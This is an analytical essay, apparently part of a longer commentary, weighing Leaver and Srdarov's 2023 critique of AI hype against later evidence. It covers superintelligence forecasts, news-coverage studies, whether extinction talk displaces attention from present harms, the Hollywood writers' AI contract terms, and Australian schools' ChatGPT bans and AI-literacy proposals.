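Some chatbot subscribers have treated the companies' calls for a slowdown as sincere. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Whatever the suit's merits, antitrust law is a real obstacle, because the joint pause that a worried firm wants can look like a cartel. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work didn't have to wait for one.

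### General intelligence, "for now at least"

Leaver and Srdarov's hedged remark that general intelligence was still science fiction was fair in 2023. But they also flatly called it a "myth" that the tools of the time were the early form of "imminent super-intelligent machines", and that claim has aged badly.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve, show how fast AI has improved. The leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, and by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. That month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Bareis cites as an example of hype von der Leyen's remark in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning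 in 2026, not around 2050. Scientists criticised the remark, but her forecast has held up better than their criticism.

There is no agreed threshold for general intelligence. If it means competence across a wide range of unfamiliar intellectual tasks, it is no longer science fiction. Sentience is a separate matter, and test scores and proofs are not evidence for or against it.

Superintelligence has not arrived, but serious forecasters think it may be close. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory, which is a narrow basis for so large a conclusion. Someone could reasonably halve those numbers, but even then the chance would be too high to call superintelligence a "myth".

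This doesn't mean that everyone who predicted superintelligence in 2023 had good reasons. The Future of Life Institute relied on the makers' own papers, and a forecast based on poor evidence can still turn out to be right. Leaver and Srdarov would have been justified if they had called the case unproven.

They would also do better to criticize the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, which people easily confuse with the claim that it is near. Someone can expect superintelligence soon if people carry on as they are, and still believe that people could prevent it. The AI Futures Project's forecast of AI able to replace the best human AI researchers was conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The pause letter's signatories likewise thought that dangerous systems might be near and that people could stop them. The Future of Life Institute cited human cloning as a technology that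 society had already halted. It has since collected more than 134,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

The makers are less consistent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described humanity as entering a passage "both turbulent and inevitable". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he stressed that the risks depend heavily on the choices of AI's builders and the societies that govern it. Both can be true if powerful AI is certain to arrive and only its consequences are open. Karpf denies that even its arrival is certain, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

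It is more convenient for a company to believe that a technology is inevitable than that it is imminent, because nobody can be blamed for building what was coming anyway. The belief that it is inevitable also confuses what one firm can do with what all of them can do together. In the two-firm example, neither firm can end the race alone, but the two can end it together.

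## Utopia, dystopia and the everyday questions in schools and Hollywood

The utopian/dystopian binary is the habit of discussing AI only as salvation or catastrophe, and it predates chatbots. According to *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (2024), people tend to stress one of these two outcomes whenever a technology looks disruptive, and ChatGPT prompted both reactions. Leaver and Srdarov reject both and argue that the binary leaves out a third option, that generative AI might be banal, or too ordinary to remark on.

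Their objection combines the questions of how large AI's effects will be and whether they will be good. Utopians and doomsayers both expect enormous effects but disagree about whether they will be good. Someone who finds AI banal thinks both are wrong about the size. Many real problems fit none of these positions. Cloning a voice to rob a pensioner, for example, doesn't threaten civilisation, but it does serious harm to the pensioner. A news story can therefore be alarming without being dystopian, and most studies of AI in the news don't capture that difference because they measure whether the tone is positive or negative.

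### How far the news followed the binary

The study closest in time to Leaver and Srdarov's article partly supports them. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, from six months before ChatGPT's launch to six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. Software labelled the situations, such as a warning or a risk, described in every sentence that mentioned AI. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it, so more than half still had none.

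Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to specific abuses, such as fraud. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one reader and from 16% to 30.5% for the other, which accounts for 40% to 50% of the increase. These vague threats are close to what Leaver and Srdarov describe, although Ryazanov and colleagues did not measure vague utopian claims.

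Newspapers had portrayed AI as much more ordinary a year earlier. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Ninety per cent concentrated on the present. Benefits dominated in 46% and costs in 37%. Only a few articles contained grandiose promises, and more expressed disappointment that AI had not lived up to earlier ones. Superintelligence hardly came up, and only five articles mentioned massive job losses.

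The sample ends five months before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't test Leaver and Srdarov's account of 2023. It does suggest that journalists could treat AI as banal. It also shows that sober coverage can lack foresight, since these newspapers were lowering expectations shortly before the technology took off.

When journalists cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of the articles were mainly positive, compared with 12% when they cited nobody with a stake. The choice of subject may partly explain this gap, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company. But Vicsek and colleagues also found journalists who cited only people with a stake and still wrote critical articles.

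Coverage after the launch was not all gloomy either. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) examined news up to November 2023 and found a broadly optimistic tone, with more reserve about regulation and security. Together, these studies support a weaker claim than "never banal". After ChatGPT, there was far more news about AI and more menace in it, but much of the coverage was about business, products and particular abuses.

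Since then, ordinary use has made AI much more banal, because most conversations with ChatGPT concern everyday matters such as practical advice and writing. But a technology that is banal to use can still change how almost everyone lives, as electricity did. AI systems that help people write emails have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Leaver and Srdarov's point about banality therefore corrects how journalists described everyday use, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much AI will change the world.

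### Does talk of extremes displace present harms?

The displacement claim is that present harms would receive more attention if people talked less about extreme futures. A fall in present harms' share of attention doesn't prove this. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles a month about AI, all on present problems, and a year later publishes sixty a month, thirty on present problems and thirty on extinction. The share about present problems has halved, but their number has tripled. The extinction articles have displaced others only if the newspaper would have published more than thirty articles on present problems without them.

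Before ChatGPT, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already worried that stories about superintelligence distracted the public from pressing issues. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the critics' argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics argue that it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, allowing companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future AI. Swoboda and colleagues reply that funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but that ChatGPT explains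 this more simply than fear of extinction does. They add that more investment could also help to solve present problems. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The point about causes is sound, but it shows only that the critics haven't proved their case.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

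The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, Study 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | Significant |
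| Capability, Study 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | Not significant |
| Likelihood, Study 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | Not significant |
| Likelihood, Study 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | Not significant |
| Impact, Study 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | Borderline (p = 0.051) |
| Impact, Study 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | Not significant |

The fall in perceived impact in Study 2 is the only result that fits the displacement claim, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

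The article's title is still somewhat too strong. Participants read a few headlines once, but the public heard about extinction for months. Participants could also rate every risk highly, while an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose among them. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

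Warnings about extinction may also take less attention from other issues than their critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages succeed.

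The attention of the press and lawmakers can differ from public concern. Some evidence on the press comes from Sweden, where Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, classified 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. Eleven centred on long-term or hypothetical risks, 31 on short-term risks and 32 on no risk at all. Pieces on short-term risks increased the most after ChatGPT appeared. No politician in the sample wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven pieces on it. Discussion of extinction did not crowd out everyday problems in this sample, though it is small and comes from one country.

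American state politicians paid even less attention to the dystopian extreme of runaway AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports by 18 state committees on AI. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, although 48% of the research papers used for comparison did. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the reports.

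The utopian extreme may do more to distract from present harms. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how deeply the committees discussed AI's benefits and risks in each sector. For government services, benefits received 83% of the possible score and risks 58%. For agriculture, the committees mentioned no risks. The committees also tended to treat the spread of AI as unavoidable, which leaves little reason to ask whether a public service should use it at all.

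Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, describes something similar in six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At a later hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. Leach argues that such promises made present harms seem justified. She offers quotations rather than counts, though, and two of the six hearings dealt with immediate concerns, journalism and election deepfakes. Blumenthal also said he did not expect a pause in AI development, so the pause letter had not set his agenda.

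Governments sometimes did focus on one kind of risk at the expense of another. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to address problems such as bias. However, President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The claim that attention to existential risk displaces attention to other harms is therefore plausible for a single meeting with a fixed timetable, but the evidence does not support it as a general rule.

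Even where displacement occurs, it is bad only if the neglected problem deserved the attention more. A hospital may be right to move nurses from a routine clinic to an epidemic. Leaver and Srdarov can call the displacement a mistake only if extreme outcomes are too unlikely or too distant to deserve the time. That is harder to believe now than it was in 2023, when they called the approach of superintelligence a myth.

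### What the Hollywood writers bargained for

Hollywood was also divided between utopian and dystopian views of AI. In spring 2023 Greg Brockman of OpenAI imagined viewers using AI to rewrite the unpopular ending of *Game of Thrones* and put themselves in the show. The screenwriter Danny Strong called AI "terrifying", as Fortune (2023) reported. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike on 2 May. Pay in the streaming era was the main reason, but fear that studios would use chatbots to write or rewrite scripts was also a leading one. Goethe-Institut's *Writers Take on AI in Hollywood* reports that the union's leaders presented the dispute as a story of man against machine, in the tradition of *The Terminator*.

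The guild's demands were much less dramatic. The studios first rejected them and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The strike lasted 148 days, until late September, and the two sides then agreed on the following terms.

| What the guild asked for | What it won |
|---|---|
| AI may not write or rewrite scripts | AI output does not count as a writer's work, and a studio cannot require a writer to use AI |
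| Studios may not use AI output as source material | AI output cannot reduce a writer's credit or rights, and a studio must disclose any that it gives a writer |
| Studios may not train AI on members' scripts | No ban, but the guild kept the right to argue that such training is unlawful or breaches the contract |

The rule on source material matters because writers earn less for revising someone else's script than for writing an original one. Without it, a studio could generate a poor draft in minutes, hire a writer to fix it and pay only for a rewrite. Under the contract, the studio may still generate the draft, but it has to treat the writer as the first author. Writers can also use AI if the studio agrees.

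This was a practical answer to an immediate problem. The writers were already on strike for it in May and June 2023, when, according to Leaver and Srdarov, utopian and dystopian extremes were displacing such problems. The frightening story may even have helped the writers. The Markup's *The Writers Strike Over AI Is Bigger Than Hollywood* (2023) predicted that a contract with limits on AI could encourage workers in other industries, and famous people on picket lines drew attention that a dispute about the definition of source material would never have attracted alone. But the writers also had a union, a contract due for renewal and the power to stop production, and workers without these can win nothing even when they attract just as much sympathy.

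The hardest question, whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, remained open. The contract ran only until 1 May 2026, so both sides could revisit the question in the next negotiation.

### From school bans to a national framework

Australian schools also had to decide from the start whether to allow ChatGPT. In early 2023 New South Wales, Queensland, Victoria, Tasmania and Western Australia restricted it in state schools, largely because they feared cheating. South Australia did not, and later trialled its own chatbot, EdChat, with added safeguards.

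Leaver thought the Western Australian ban would fail and be unfair. Pupils could get around a school's firewall with a phone or a virtual private network, and those from richer families would find it easier. He suspected many pupils had never thought of cheating with ChatGPT until they read about the bans. *Beyond Cheating* adds that system-wide bans on technology in Australia have tended to cover state schools but not Catholic or independent ones, which teach more than a third of the country's pupils. A ban meant to protect fairness could therefore give pupils at those schools more practice with the new tools than state pupils get.

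The bans did not last long. In October 2023, the month Leaver and Srdarov's article appeared, Australia's education ministers backed a national framework that opened the way for schools to use generative AI from 2024. Its principles address everyday questions of teaching and learning, wellbeing, transparency, fairness, accountability, and privacy and safety.

A temporary ban can still be sensible. ChatGPT appeared with almost no warning just before the Australian summer holidays, and teachers needed time to change assignments that it could complete in seconds. Schools also have a duty to protect children's personal data, which children are unlikely to think about when typing into a free website. Leaver was right that a ban could not keep the technology away from pupils, but it could give schools a few months to prepare.

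### Testing and playing with AI in the classroom

Leaver and Srdarov propose that schools treat generative AI as something to be "tested, examined, scrutinised, and played with". In a history lesson, for example, pupils could ask a chatbot for five sources on a local event and check whether each one exists. They could word the same question in two ways and compare the answers, or ask for a picture of a typical family and discuss who is missing. Play matters because pupils can follow up an odd result instead of hiding it when their experiments aren't marked.

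The proposal aims to give pupils a realistic understanding of AI and to prepare them for lives in which they will use it. Examining a chatbot serves the first aim, but the second also requires regular use, for which the evidence on learning is more worrying.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. Compared with students who had used only books and notes, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI, and those who had practised with the tutoring version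 scored about the same.

This is evidence against letting pupils use a chatbot as a shortcut while they learn a skill, but not against teaching them how chatbots fail. A class can spend an hour testing a chatbot and then do algebra without it. The experiment also shows that design matters, because the two chatbots used the same underlying model. A school that considers only whether to ban or allow AI overlooks these differences in design.

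Classroom testing may not make AI seem less magical. The marketing studies linked knowledge of AI to seeing less magic in it, but they did not test the effect of teaching. A pupil who catches a chatbot inventing a book may become more careful, while one who watches it solve a difficult problem may be more impressed than before, perhaps rightly. A fair test has to allow for both results, so teachers shouldn't set out to prove that AI is stupid.

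AI literacy also appeals to politicians for a less admirable reason: it requires little of companies. Schools can teach children to spot biased images without anyone being obliged to fix the image generator. AI literacy was one of the most common recommendations in the state reports that Migineishvili and colleagues studied. Vermont's committee recommended programmes to raise awareness of AI among students, teachers and the public, but no new regulations specific to AI.

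Leaver and Srdarov's 2025 article and report on children widen the subject from the classroom to childhood as a whole. This wider scope shows a limit of the 2023 proposal. A teacher can choose which chatbot a class examines and supervise pupils as they use it, but many children meet generative AI at home, in apps they already have. For example, the sticker generator Leaver tested in 2023 was part of Instagram.
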